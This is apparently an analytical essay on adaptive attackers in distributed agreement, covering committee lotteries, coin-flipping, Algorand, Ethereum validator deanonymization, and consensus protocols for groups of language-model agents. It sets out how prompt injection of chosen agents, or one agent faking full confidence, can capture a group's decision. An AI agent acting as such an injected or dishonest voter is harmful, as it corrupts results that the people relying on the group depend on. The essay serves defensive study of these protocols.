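The usual way to reduce the number of messages is to let a few parties decide for everyone. Suppose 100 parties choose a committee of seven by lot, and the rest accept whatever its majority decides. The attacker can corrupt 20 parties. A static attacker, which must name them before the draw, holds four or more seats in about 450 million of the 16 billion possible committees, or 2.8%. An adaptive attacker, which can wait until the names are public, needs only four of its 20 corruptions to control the majority every time. A static attacker that corrupted only four parties would have all four drawn about once in 112,000 attempts.

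A larger committee protects against the static attacker long before it protects against the adaptive one.

| Committee size, out of 100 | Static attacker, 20 corruptions | Adaptive attacker, 20 corruptions | Corruptions the adaptive attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.8% | 100% | 4 |
| 21 | 0.015% | 100% | 11 |
| 41 | 0% | 0% | 21, one more than it has |

Against the adaptive attacker, an announced committee needs at least 2t + 1 members, so its size must grow in proportion to t. The guessing bound from the previous section doesn't help here, because there are far too many ways to choose 20 victims out of 100.

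Lewko and Lewko (2013), in *On the Complexity of Asynchronous Agreement Against Powerful Adversaries*, discuss a fast agreement algorithm by Kapron and co-workers that tolerates almost a third of the parties being corrupt, provided the adversary is static. Small committees repeatedly elect smaller groups until one final committee remains, which runs a slow, robust protocol and tells everyone else the result. An adaptive adversary "can simply wait for the final committee to be determined" and then attack it.

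The 100% figures assume that the attacker learns the committee members' names before they act and that every corruption succeeds. Prompt injection may satisfy neither assumption. If each attempt independently succeeds 10% of the time and the attacker gets one attempt per agent, attacking all seven members corrupts a majority in only about 0.27% of runs. An attacker who sends the same injection to all 100 agents before the draw has the same chance of corrupting a majority. Waiting for the names helps when the attacker can corrupt only a few agents but does so reliably, or when the attacker needs the names to write a convincing message.

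### Seven voters and two corruptions

An agreement theorem guarantees that honest parties reach the same answer, but not that the answer is right. Suppose seven agents judge whether an invoice is genuine, and the majority decides. Each agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who wants the group to be wrong can corrupt two agents.

Each of the seven agents is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, so without an attack at least four are right in 96.7% of cases. A static attacker corrupts two voters before the vote and makes them answer wrongly. At least four of the other five must then be right, which happens 73.7% of the time. An adaptive attacker who cannot recall votes does no better, even if the agents vote publicly one after another. It has to corrupt a voter before that voter's answer exists, so whichever two it picks, five independent votes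 remain, each still right 80% of the time. An attacker who can replace two votes after seeing all of them can change two right answers into wrong ones. The group then needs at least six right votes before the attack, and its accuracy falls to 57.7%.

Waiting doesn't raise the attacker's success rate here, but it reduces the number of corruptions. After seeing the first five votes, the attacker knows whether the last two can change the result. In 74% of runs it doesn't need to corrupt anyone, because the group has already settled on an answer or is certain to get it wrong unaided. On average it corrupts 0.46 voters per run instead of two, which lowers its risk of discovery.

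All four figures are for voters who are equally good, make independent errors and do not influence one another. The table shows how often the group is right when those conditions change.

| Voters | No attack | Static | Adaptive, no recall | Two votes replaced after being seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 96.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 57.7% |
| Two know the answer, the other five are right 72% of the time | 97.6% | 73.9% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
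| Honest voters always give the same answer, right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Honest voters copy the first speaker, whom a lottery picks | 80% | 57.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the average voter is still right 80% of the time, but the two agents who know the answer change from invoice to invoice and identify themselves in the discussion before the vote. An adaptive attacker corrupts those two and does as much damage as an attacker who rewrites votes. If the same two agents were always the experts, a static attacker could find them in advance and would also reduce the group's accuracy to 57.0%.

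The third row resembles seven copies of one model that make the same mistakes. Two corruptions cannot outvote five identical answers, so the attacker gains nothing, but the group is no better than a single agent. In the last row, the lottery announces the first speaker before it speaks. A static attacker has corrupted that speaker in two runs out of seven, while an adaptive attacker needs only one corruption to decide the outcome. The gap between static and adaptive attackers depends on how uneven the voters' influence is and when the attacker can see it, and has little to do with the average voter's accuracy.

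### Tossing a coin that nobody controls

Large agreement protocols often need a common coin, a random bit that all honest parties see and an attacker cannot fix in advance. Against static adversaries, the standard method is to elect a leader and use the leader's toss. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park (2015), in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited*, call this approach "inherently unsuitable" for adaptive adversaries.

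Ben-Or and Linial analysed an alternative without a leader in 1985. Every party broadcasts a random bit, and the majority bit becomes the shared coin. Suppose 100 parties toss, ties count as 1, and the attacker wants a 0. An attacker who can replace tosses after seeing them needs to corrupt only enough parties to outweigh the surplus of ones, which is usually small.

| Method | Attacker | Chance of a 0 |
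|---|---|---|
| Majority of 100 tosses | None | 46% |
| Majority of 100 tosses | 5 tosses replaced after being seen | 82% |
| Majority of 100 tosses | 10 tosses replaced after being seen | 97% |
| Majority of 100 tosses | 20 tosses replaced after being seen | 99.996% |
| Fairly elected leader tosses | Static, 20 corruptions | 60% |
| Fairly elected leader tosses | Adaptive, 1 corruption | 100% |

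The typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of parties, so the majority coin tolerates roughly √n adaptive corruptions. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol could do much better. Goldwasser and co-authors confirmed this, up to logarithmic factors, for one-round protocols with messages of any length, where the adversary can replace messages after reading them. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (Haitner and Karidi-Heller, 2020) proved it, also up to logarithmic factors, for protocols with any number of rounds and an ordinary adaptive adversary. Static adversaries are far easier to resist, since one known protocol tolerates any fraction of corrupt parties below one half.

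Haitner and Karidi-Heller measure how much the next message would typically move the expected result, whereas earlier attacks looked for the message that could change the outcome most. Their attack corrupts the next sender with a probability proportional to this typical change. A corrupted sender still chooses its message at random, with odds shifted slightly in the attacker's favour. The attacked run therefore stays close to an honest one, which makes the attack possible to analyse over many rounds.

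The theorem has practical limits. It assumes an adversary with unlimited computing power who reads every message, and it guarantees only that the adversary can usually force one of the two outcomes, which may not be the one it wants. In one protocol, for example, each party sends a 0 with probability 1/n, and the coin is 1 only if nobody sends a 0. A single corrupted party can force a 0, but n/2 adaptive corruptions can raise the chance of a 1 only from about 37% to about 61%. The attack's proven failure probability, 1/log log n, also shrinks so slowly that the theorem guarantees little for a group of ten or a hundred.

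### How many rounds adaptivity costs

Randomised agreement protocols use the common coin to break deadlocks. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* presents a protocol that repeats the following phase, assuming that fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt.

1. Every party sends its current value to everyone. A party that receives one value at least n − t times adopts it and marks it as decided.
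2. Every party sends its value and mark again. A party that sees n − t decided marks for one value finishes with that value. With at least t + 1 marks, it adopts the value and continues. Otherwise it adopts the result of a coin toss.

Two honest parties can never mark different values in the same phase, because the two groups of n − t supporters would have to share an honest party, and honest parties send everyone the same value in step 1. So if any honest party has a decided value, the coin only needs to match that value, and the attacker has to fix it before the toss.

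A different committee produces the coin in each phase, with membership fixed in advance by identification number. The attacker knows the committees but cannot see the tosses until they are made. The paper proves that a committee of s parties still produces each value with probability at least 1/12 if the attacker corrupts fewer than ½√s of its members, even if it chooses them after seeing their tosses.

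With 10,000 parties in 100 committees of 100, spoiling one committee takes at least five corruptions, so an attacker with 100 corruptions can spoil at most 20. If it spoils the first 20, the parties need at most 12 more phases on average, so they agree after about 64 rounds and finish a few rounds later. A deterministic protocol that tolerates t = 100 corruptions needs at least 101 rounds.

The next table compares the known results for a million parties. It omits constant factors and uses base-2 logarithms, so the figures show how the bounds grow, not actual running times.

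| Result | Adversary | Rounds | t = 1,000 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for deterministic protocols | Static or adaptive | t + 1 | 1,001 | 100,001 |
| Protocol by Goldwasser, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan, 2006 | Static | log n | 20 | 20 |
| Protocol by Chor and Coan, 1985 | Adaptive | t / log n | 50 | 5,000 |
| Protocol of 2025 | Adaptive | the smaller of t² log n / n and t / log n | 20 | 5,000 |
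| Lower bound by Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or, 1998 | Adaptive | t / √(n log n) | below 1 | 22 |
| Lower bound by Efron, 2026 | Adaptive | t² / (n log n) | below 1 | 500 |

The 2006 protocol works as long as slightly less than a third of the parties are corrupt, and its number of rounds doesn't depend on t, the number of corrupt parties. Against adaptive adversaries, Chor and Coan's protocol was the best known for four decades. The 2025 protocol improves on it only when t is well below n/log² n, where n is the number of parties. For a million parties, that threshold is about 2,500.

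Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or showed that an adaptive adversary can force agreement to take more rounds, even if it can only crash parties. Their attacker sees each round's random choices and then crashes about √(n log n) of the n parties, which is enough to keep the group undecided for one more round. It has to do this every round, so with t crashes in total it can delay agreement for roughly t/√(n log n) rounds.

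Efron found an attack that needs fewer corruptions when the adversary also controls what corrupted parties send. If all random choices are fixed for R rounds, the protocol becomes deterministic, and crashing at most one party per round can keep it undecided. There are at most about n raised to a constant multiple of R such crash schedules, so one of them must leave the randomised protocol undecided with a probability p of at least one over that number. Although p is tiny, Efron proves that an adaptive attacker can force any event of probability p by corrupting about √(n log(1/p)) parties, which here is about √(n R log n). An attacker with t corruptions can therefore keep the protocol undecided for about t²/(n log n) rounds. Fewer corruptions are needed because a party corrupted in one round keeps working for the attacker in every later round.

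When t is much smaller than n, Efron's bound is within a factor of about log² n of the 2025 protocol, which nearly settles the question for this adversary. But this adversary is extreme. It is strongly adaptive and has full information, including each random choice as soon as a party makes it. Efron notes that if the channels are private, or if the adversary has limited computing power and cannot see inside honest parties, known protocols finish in a roughly constant number of rounds on average, even with adaptive corruption.

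All of these results assume a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time. If the adversary also controls delivery times, the early protocols by Ben-Or and by Bracha can take exponentially many rounds, and the best protocols that tolerate nearly a third of the parties being corrupt take on the order of n⁴ rounds. Lewko and Lewko show that any protocol that never errs and finishes with probability one needs exponential time against an adversary that can repeatedly wipe the memories of up to a fixed fraction of the parties. They call this adversary "strongly adaptive", although it erases memories rather than messages.

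### Erasing messages forces quadratic communication

Adaptive corruption can require more messages as well as more rounds. With static corruption, a random committee can run an agreement protocol and send the result to the rest, so most parties send nothing. Abraham and colleagues prove that no protocol can cut messages this much against a strongly adaptive adversary. If a protocol lets a sender broadcast a bit correctly with probability at least 3/4 + ε against t corruptions, honest parties must send at least (εt)² messages on average. For a protocol that works 95% of the time against 300 corruptions, that is 3,600 messages. For ten agents and three corruptions, the formula gives less than one message, so the theorem doesn't constrain groups that small.

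The proof compares two runs, both with a sender whose bit is 0.

1. The attacker corrupts a group V of t/2 parties. They behave honestly, except that they don't write to one another and each ignores the first t/2 messages it receives. The sender and the parties outside V are honest, so those parties must output 0.
2. The attacker leaves one randomly chosen member of V, called p, honest and corrupts the others. Whenever a party outside V tries to send p one of its first t/2 messages, the attacker corrupts that party and erases the message.

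If the honest parties send few messages, p probably receives no more than t/2 of them, so in the second run it receives nothing. The parties outside V see the same thing in both runs and still output 0. But p has to guess the sender's bit, and it outputs 0 at most half the time, because the attacker picked V from parties that do so when they receive nothing. If parties that receive nothing tend to output 0 instead, the attacker reverses the bits. The attacker corrupts at most t parties in total.

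In a deterministic protocol, the attacker can work out in advance who will send messages to p. Dolev and Reischuk used this in 1985 to prove the quadratic bound even for static adversaries. In a randomised protocol, the attacker can't predict the senders, so it has to catch each message as a party sends it. If it can't erase messages that have already been sent, corrupting the sender at that point is too late to stop the message from reaching p.

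### How protocols get below the quadratic bound

If the adversary cannot erase messages, a protocol can rely on a small number of voters, provided nobody can identify them beforehand. In Abraham and colleagues' protocol, each party runs a private lottery with its own secret key and attaches a proof of winning to its vote. This kind of secret self-selection also works in practice on running blockchains. But hiding the voters until they vote is not enough, because an attacker can still use a voter after it has voted.

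Suppose 100,000 parties each have a 3% chance of winning the right to vote, and a decision needs 2,000 votes. The attacker can corrupt 20,000 parties. It waits until 2,000 votes for "pay" have appeared, corrupts those 2,000 voters, and has them reuse their proofs of winning to vote "don't pay". Both decisions now have enough votes, although the attacker has erased nothing.

Chen and Micali prevent this with erasure. Each voter signs with a key that works only for the current round, then deletes it immediately, so an attacker who corrupts the voter a moment later cannot sign a second vote. Abraham and colleagues avoid erasure by holding a separate lottery for each answer. A party that has won the right to vote "pay" is no more likely than anyone else to win the right to vote "don't pay", so corrupting it gives the attacker no special advantage.

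In the example, the 80,000 honest parties enter one lottery each and the 20,000 corrupt ones enter both, which makes 120,000 entries and about 3,600 winning votes. Two conflicting decisions would need 4,000 votes, and the chance of that many winners is below one in a billion. About 3% of the parties vote, and a larger system would need a smaller share.

This method requires some trusted setup, such as a registry of public keys. Abraham and colleagues show that without it, no protocol in which parties send at most C messages to everyone can reach agreement with probability above 5/6 against C adaptive corruptions.

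Chan and colleagues use the same separate lotteries to shorten the Dolev–Strong protocol when most parties are corrupt. Only the signatures of a small committee count, and everyone else forwards messages in an extra half-round. An adaptive attacker could corrupt all of a public committee, so each bit gets its own secret one. The number of rounds then depends on the acceptable failure rate and the fraction of honest parties, and no longer on t itself. The protocol still assumes that the attacker cannot erase messages, and they leave open whether anything comparable is possible against an attacker who can.

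Even without erasure, an adaptive adversary forces parties to communicate more when half or more of them may be corrupt. *Communication Lower Bounds for Cryptographic Broadcast Protocols* (Blum, Boyle and colleagues, 2023) gives a protocol in which each party sends very little, even though a static adversary holds any constant fraction of the parties. An adaptive adversary can silence a sender who writes to only a few others, just as it can in a flooding network. The paper extends this to parties that have nothing to announce. If the adversary can corrupt n/2 + k parties, it can force any such party it chooses to contact more than k others. It splits the remaining parties into two camps that appear to hold different answers, and corrupts each honest party that the target writes to. The target can't tell which camp is honest until the adversary runs out of corruptions.

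Ducros, Loss and Rambaud (2026), in *Strong Efficiency Lower Bounds for Byzantine Agreement*, extend the lower bounds to the ordinary adaptive adversary, partly because they consider an adversary that can erase messages arguably unrealistic. They prove two new communication bounds for settings that earlier proofs had left open, one where the only preparation is a random string that everybody can read and one where parties may use idealised signatures.

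They also prove that a randomised protocol in which only some parties speak must either erase secrets or let the parties' inputs affect who speaks. Chen and Micali's short-lived keys take the first route, and holding a separate lottery for each answer appears to take the second. An agent system could take the first route by keeping its signing keys in software outside the model's context.

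## Running blockchains: can an attacker find the leader in time?

A blockchain is a ledger, usually of payments, that thousands of computers keep jointly without a central operator. They add entries in batches called blocks. For each block, one party, the leader, proposes the contents and others vote on them. Blockchains are the largest running systems that assign these roles by lottery while strangers can read the traffic, so they show how long a leader can stay hidden in practice. Algorand keeps its leader secret until the leader has acted, while Ethereum publishes its schedule of leaders several minutes ahead.

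### Algorand's private lottery

In *Algorand*, Chen and Micali (2016) designed their system for an adversary who reads every message and can corrupt any user instantly. They measure the corruption budget by money, not by number of users, so honest users must own more than two thirds of the money in the system. The live network's settings may differ from this design.

The lottery uses a verifiable random function. *A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (2020) defines this as a function that takes a secret key and an input and returns a random-looking value with a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can check the proof, but only the owner of the secret key can compute the value. Chen and Micali build theirs from a signature scheme that allows exactly one valid signature per message. A user signs the input, and a hash function turns the signature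 into a number between 0 and 1. Signing the same input again gives the same number, so a user who loses cannot retry for a better one.

One round works as follows.

1. The last block contains a random-looking string called the seed. Each user signs the seed together with the round number and the step number, and hashes the signature. A user whose number falls below a threshold is a candidate for leader, and nobody else can tell.
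2. Each candidate prepares a block in private, then sends it out with the signature from step 1, which proves the win. The candidate with the lowest number is the leader.
3. All users draw again with a new step number. The winners form a committee, vote on the leader's block and attach their own proofs.
4. Another draw picks a new committee for each further voting step, until enough members have signed the same block.
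5. Each voter signs with a key that works for one step only, and destroys the key after using it.

The threshold in step 1 is the lowest that keeps the chance of having no honest candidate at or below one in a trillion. If honest users hold 80% of the money, this gives about 35 candidates per round. *Dandelion* (2021) explains that each unit of money acts as a separate ticket in the draw, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a fortune across many accounts.

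Step 1 relies on a seed that the adversary cannot steer. If the seed were a hash of the last block's payments, a corrupt leader could add small payments until the hash made one of its own accounts the next leader. Chen and Micali warn that an adversary with a thousandth of the money could control every round this way. They therefore compute the new seed from the leader's signature on the old one, which leaves a corrupt leader only a few options, such as forcing an empty block. They prove that if honest users hold 80% of the money, an honest user leads more than 74% of the rounds. New accounts must also wait a number of rounds before they can win, since an adversary could otherwise keep adding accounts to influence later draws.

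Steps 2 to 4 rely on the adversary being unable to recall messages. Once the leader sends its block, the adversary knows who the leader is and can corrupt it, but the block is already spreading from user to user. The design assumes that every honest message reaches at least 95% of honest users within a known time. This assumption rules out the attack on flooding networks by Matt and colleagues, although Algorand's users, like those in flooding networks, pass messages on through a few random neighbours. An attacker who controlled the leader's internet connection could also stop the block without corrupting anyone, but it would need that control before the leader sends the block, while the lottery still hides who the leader is.

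Voting reveals who the voters are, so an attacker could target a voter who had to vote twice between the two votes. Drawing a new committee for every step prevents this, provided the members need no private information from the previous step. Chen and Micali call this property player replaceability. According to *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025), it means that security does not depend on any fixed participant staying available or honest. Player replaceability also needs a large population, because successive committees drawn from a small one would consist mostly of the same users.

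Step 5 stops an adversary from corrupting a round's voters afterwards and having them certify a second block. As with erasure in secure computation, nobody can check that a user has deleted anything. *Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) objects that users have no reason to delete their old keys, since they might be able to sell them later. In the formal model a user who sells a key counts as corrupt, so the theorem still holds. But the assumption that honest users hold two thirds of the money becomes harder to believe, because people who would never attack the system might still sell a key they no longer need. If an adversary did forge a block this way, only newcomers could mistake it for the real one, because users who had followed the chain would already have the real block.

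A captured leader has little power in Algorand. It can leave payments out or propose an empty block, but it cannot forge them, because each payer signs their own payments. The signer in the invoice example has more power, because it could send the money anywhere.

### Ethereum's published schedule

In Ethereum, anyone can become a validator by locking up 32 units of its currency, ether, and more than a million validators were active in 2024. Time is divided into twelve-second slots, and one validator proposes a block in each. A public lottery picks the proposers, and everyone can see each proposer's identifying number at least about six minutes before its turn. To interfere with a proposer, an attacker also needs the network address of the machine that runs it, which the number doesn't reveal.

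Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024), in *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, found those addresses by observing which votes each machine sent. Each validator votes once in every 32 slots, and the network spreads the votes over 64 channels to save traffic. A machine normally relays other validators' votes on only two channels, but it sends its own validators' votes on whichever channels they belong to. If a machine that relays channels 12 and 13 keeps sending one validator's votes on channels 5, 40 and 61 as well, that validator probably runs on it. To link a validator to a machine that relays two channels, the researchers required about 87% of the validator's votes received from that machine to fall outside those two channels. They also set further conditions to screen out patchy connections.

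The researchers ran four listening machines for three days in May 2024 and kept long enough connections with 4,372 others to analyze them, about half of the reachable network. They located 161,057 validators, more than 15% of the total, after leaving out 17 machines that appeared to be relay services. No list of true addresses exists to check these results against, but for 762 of the 794 peers that two or more listening machines had observed, the machines produced identical sets of validators. Each machine cost about $100 a day, and the researchers estimate that a home connection and less than $1,000 of hardware would be enough. They located the validators from the pattern of messages, which a measure to reduce traffic had made informative, without breaking any encryption.

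A proposer has about four seconds to publish its block. During that time, an attacker who knows the machine's address can flood it with traffic or divert its internet routes. The next proposer is most likely to benefit, because it can collect the fees and trading profits from transactions the silenced validator would have included. Someone who runs 1,000 of a million validators proposes a block about every 3 hours and 20 minutes. If they can locate the preceding proposer 15% of the time, they get an opportunity to attack about once a day, not accounting for victims who have protected themselves.

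Heimbach and colleagues identified machines but attacked none. *Secret Leader Election in Ethereum PoS* (Burianová, Perešíni and Homoliak, 2025) simulated such attacks. Neither study reports a real attack that silenced a scheduled proposer, but one could be hard to recognise. In one simulation, the attacker struck members of a chosen group only when their turn came, and stopped about 70% of them from proposing. Only 6% to 7% of all slots went without a block, a rate that ordinary faults could explain.

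### Silencing a leader and controlling it

Flooding a machine stops its messages, but it does not let the attacker sign anything in the validator's name. The signing keys usually sit in a separate program, and a validator that signs conflicting messages can lose its locked ether. In the terms of the proofs, the attacker causes a crash or an omission, which is weaker than active corruption, but still chooses victims adaptively. In *YOSO*, Gentry, Halevi and colleagues consider this combination realistic because taking over servers is harder than flooding chosen ones.

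An attacker can do serious harm by repeatedly silencing leaders. Heimbach and colleagues argue that cutting off every scheduled proposer would halt the chain, and that stopping even one in ten would cause delays and instability. In the invoice example, silencing each newly elected signer would hold up the payments, but redirecting them would require controlling a signer.

An attacker could also ignore the schedule. The researchers found one machine that hosted 19,390 validators, almost 2% of the total, and should therefore propose about 140 blocks a day. It is a sensible target for a static adversary, and hiding the result of each draw would not protect it, because its share of the validators hardly changes from day to day. The researchers estimate that Ethereum could stop finalising blocks if a few hundred such large machines went offline, since finalisation needs two thirds of the validators.

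### Proposals to hide Ethereum's proposers

The Ethereum proposal *EIP-7441* would keep each proposer secret until its block appears. Its scheme, Whisk, works like a shuffle of sealed cards. Each validator publishes a pair (rG, krG) as its card, where k is the validator's secret number, r is random, and G is a public point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply both halves by another random number z to get (zrG, zkrG), which outsiders cannot link to the original. The owner can still recognise the card because the second half equals k times the first.

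Whisk draws 16,384 candidates. Over 8,192 slots, proposers shuffle the candidates' cards 128 at a time and prove that they haven't replaced any. A second draw then assigns 8,192 of the shuffled cards to the next 8,192 slots. A card's owner reveals itself only by proposing a block.

Burianová and colleagues compared Whisk with homomorphic sortition, in which validators run the draw on encrypted data and jointly decrypt only a voucher that the winner can claim. In their simulation, the attacker could link 80% of validators to an address, and 20% of validators had defences. The table gives the share of blocks that went missing.

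| Protection | Attacker strikes the expected proposer | Attacker strikes a tenth of the validators, whoever is due |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 6–8% |
| Whisk | close to 0% | 28% |
| Homomorphic sortition | close to 0% | 6–8% |

The 64% follows almost directly from the settings, since 80% of 80% is 64%. The simulation leaves out network delays and the rules for choosing between competing blocks, so it does not predict how Ethereum would fare. The 28% for Whisk is more informative. The candidates' names are public before the shuffle, so the attacker can concentrate on them.

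At Ethereum's scale, an attacker who could keep 1,600 validators offline would stop about one block in 600 if it chose them at random, and about one in ten if it chose them from Whisk's candidates. It would have to keep them offline for the whole proposing period of about 27 hours, because it could not tell when each candidate was due to propose. Without Whisk, it can stop a block by keeping one known machine offline for four seconds.

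Homomorphic sortition publishes no such list, but processing one block with 1,000 validators took more than half an hour, and Ethereum allows twelve seconds. Whisk needed about a quarter of a second. *Secret leader election*, a page on Ethereum's website, also describes a simpler idea in which each validator has a private random chance of proposing in every slot. Several validators may win the same slot, which complicates the choice of block.

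Ethereum had adopted none of these schemes by 2024, when Heimbach and colleagues wrote that no proposal had moved beyond the design stage. As of May 2026, no one had posted for three years in the threads on single secret leader election at ethresear.ch, an Ethereum research forum. Academic work has continued, including the 2025 simulation, but practical obstacles remain. In *Whisk*, an undated note, a developer calculates that the specification would cause more than 12,000 missed slots in its first year, about 0.5% of the total, and proposes a patch.

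Ethereum has meanwhile made its proposer schedule more predictable through EIP-7917, which is included in the upgrade specification *Fulu -- The Beacon Chain*. *Inside Ethereum’s Fusaka Hard Fork* gives 3 December 2025 as the planned activation date. Previously, penalties could change validators' balances, and with them the next schedule, at the last moment. According to *EIP-7917*, the change fixes the schedule in advance, which helps services that sell early promises about what a coming block will contain. Both attackers and customers who want such promises need to know who the next proposer is.

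### Roles that send a single message

Gentry and colleagues generalized the idea behind Algorand's committees into a model for secure computation called "you only speak once", or YOSO. A role, such as "third member of the committee for round eight", sends one message and then ceases to exist. A separate mechanism assigns roles to machines at random and in secret. Bitcoin is similar in that a miner computes in private until it finds a valid block, publishes it, and has no further duty.

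An adversary who corrupts a machine gets whatever roles that machine holds. It can choose machines adaptively but cannot choose roles, so Gentry and colleagues can treat every corrupted role as randomly chosen. The adversary still controls how those roles behave. Secret assignment thus prevents an adaptive adversary from targeting roles any better than chance, as long as no role needs to speak twice.

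Many standard techniques need a party to speak twice, for instance to commit to a value and then answer a challenge about it. A role that holds secrets must also pass them on. If it gave them all to one successor, the adversary could learn them by corrupting either of the two, so the role splits them among a later committee. But it must then send private messages to machines that nobody can identify yet. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* points out that if the recipients could be identified, an attacker watching the network would target them.

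Gentry and colleagues describe one solution, in which a secretly chosen machine picks another at random and publishes a disguised version of that machine's public key. Others can encrypt to the key without learning whose it is. But a role is corrupt if either machine is. With 20% of machines corrupt, 36% of roles are, and the roles lose their honest majority once about 29% of machines are corrupt.

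These protocols are still resource-intensive. *SCALES* calls YOSO computation impractical for this reason and proposes a lighter variant in which only the servers have short-lived roles. *Nested YOSO MPC* (Abraham, Chouatt and colleagues, 2025) still lists heavy communication among the limitations of existing ways to assign roles.

### From machines to agents

The Ethereum measurements cover the first half of an adaptive attack, finding the target. A patient outsider can cheaply use message patterns to build a list of machines, and can know which one to attack before it acts. Blockchains offer much less evidence about the second half, taking control of the machine in time. Chen and Micali call their own assumption of instant corruption pessimistic, because gaining full control of a user's operations should take some time.

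With prompt injection, the chosen agent can be harder to identify but easier to reach. Anyone can join Ethereum's network and listen, but the ten agents in the invoice example exchange messages inside a company's systems, where an outsider may see nothing. To reach the chosen agent, the attacker needs no network address, only a document or email that the agent will read. If the agent obeys the planted text, the attack takes effect at once.

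Corrupting a blockchain's participants also costs more than corrupting language-model agents. Gaining a third of the voting power in Algorand means buying or capturing a third of its money, and an Ethereum validator that misbehaves risks its deposit. An agent has no deposit to lose, and an extra injection costs almost nothing, so the assumption that an attacker can corrupt at most t participants is easier to justify for a blockchain than for a group of agents.

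Choosing a new committee for each step also protects small groups less than large ones. Any two committees of seven drawn from the same ten agents share at least four members, so an adversary who corrupts the first committee after it votes already controls a majority of the second. Using ten different agents for each step would remove the overlap, but the new agents would still have to read the invoice, including any instruction planted in it.

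## What agreement protocols for language-model agents assume about the attacker

Designers of agent systems have begun to use ideas from Byzantine agreement when a group of agents must settle on one answer, and some of their protocols tolerate far more bad agents than the classical limit of one third. How well such a protocol would handle an attacker who picks victims during the run depends on what its designers counted as a bad agent and whether they proved that tolerance or tested it.

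### Six bad agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that its protocol, CP-WBFT, found the right answers with six of seven agents faulty, a fault rate of 85.7%. The version published in March 2026 repeats the figure.

In CP-WBFT, every answer has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each agent adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break ties. Zheng and colleagues obtain the score either by asking the model how confident it is or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right.

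The experiments used groups built from pairs of stronger and weaker models, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, and fixed the bad agents and their positions in the network before each run. The reported results suggest that many of these bad agents were not hostile. In the tests with stated confidence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the seven agents were right 59% to 70% of the time before they exchanged any messages. One honest agent can contribute at most 14 points, so the six "malicious" agents must have answered correctly more than half the time.

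In the tests with the classifier, all six bad agents always gave wrong answers, and the group still answered all ten questions correctly. This shows that the classifier could recognise a right answer. However, Zheng and colleagues had chosen the ten questions because strong models get them right and weak ones often don't. Even if the questions had been picked at random, a perfect score on ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

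This is consistent with the one-third limit, which comes from liars telling different things to honest parties who must then agree with one another. A single honest agent has no other honest party to disagree with. CP-WBFT's figure measures how often the group's answer is correct, which is separate from whether the honest agents agree.

The protocol is also easy to capture. If one agent claims a confidence of 1.0, every less confident neighbour adopts its answer. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* reports a test of this with four strong agents, two weak ones and one dishonest agent that repeated a weak model's answers with full confidence. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, the strong agents started at 78% accuracy, and the fully connected group finished at 0%. An attacker has no reason to wait before choosing a target, because any of the seven agents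 will do. The classifier would be harder to fool, but whoever runs an agent could still report a false score for it.

### A limit on bad neighbours

The same researchers propose Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores what agents claim about themselves. Each agent grades its neighbours' answers with its own model. It then discards up to F of the answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, and rewrites its answer using the remaining answers. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls.

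The threat model allows any number of bad agents in total, as long as no reliable agent has more than F of them as neighbours. A large, sparse network can therefore contain many bad agents if they are far apart, but four bad neighbours around one reliable agent would exceed a limit of F = 3. The network must also be connected well enough that, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it.

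The researchers prove two properties under these conditions:

- Every answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. If a worse one survived, the agent must already have discarded F others that were no better, which would give it F + 1 bad neighbours.
- After every agent has discarded up to F messages, at least one agent can still reach all the others through the remaining links. The proof does not show that this agent is honest.

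Neither property guarantees that the group agrees or that its answer is right. The first concerns scores, so the filter keeps a wrong answer if an agent's model grades it highly. The researchers acknowledge the reverse problem, in which an overconfident agent discards correct answers and stays wrong.

They do not discuss adaptive corruption, but their definition partly covers it. An agent counts as bad if it deviates in any round, so one that an attacker takes over in round three counts as bad from the start. Both properties hold in every round for any set of bad agents within the limit, so they also hold against an adaptive adversary that stays within it. The network's links don't change, so even a static attacker can work out in advance which four agents surround a victim.

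The set of bad agents did not change during a test run. On 100 competition-style mathematics problems, the majority answer in a fully connected group was right 80% of the time, compared with 43% under CP-WBFT. A strong agent working alone scored about 81%. On HMMT-25, another mathematics competition, a group of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three liars scored 93.3%, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT. The four strong agents had scored 100% before talking to the others. The filter therefore prevented most of the damage but did not make the group better than its best members.

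These comparisons also favor Self-Anchored Consensus over its rival, because the lying agents relied mainly on a false confidence score, which Self-Anchored Consensus does not use. No attacker in the tests wrote a wrong answer designed to get a high grade from the agents that evaluate it.

### Removing the leader

DecentLLMs, the protocol in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, has no leader, because an attacker can target a leader and each failed leader adds another round of slow model calls. A group of workers answers the question in parallel, and a group of evaluators scores every answer on five criteria. A broadcast protocol prevents an agent from sending different versions of a message to different recipients. The evaluators then combine their scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, and choose the answer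 with the best combined score.

The designers assume an honest majority in each group, and their formula allows at most two bad evaluators out of seven. They argue that the geometric median then reliably supports choosing the best answer. It keeps a minority from moving a score arbitrarily far, but a minority can still reverse a close result. The invented scores below use a single criterion, for which the geometric median is the ordinary median.

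| Answer | Five honest evaluators | Two corrupted evaluators | Median of the honest scores | Median of all seven |
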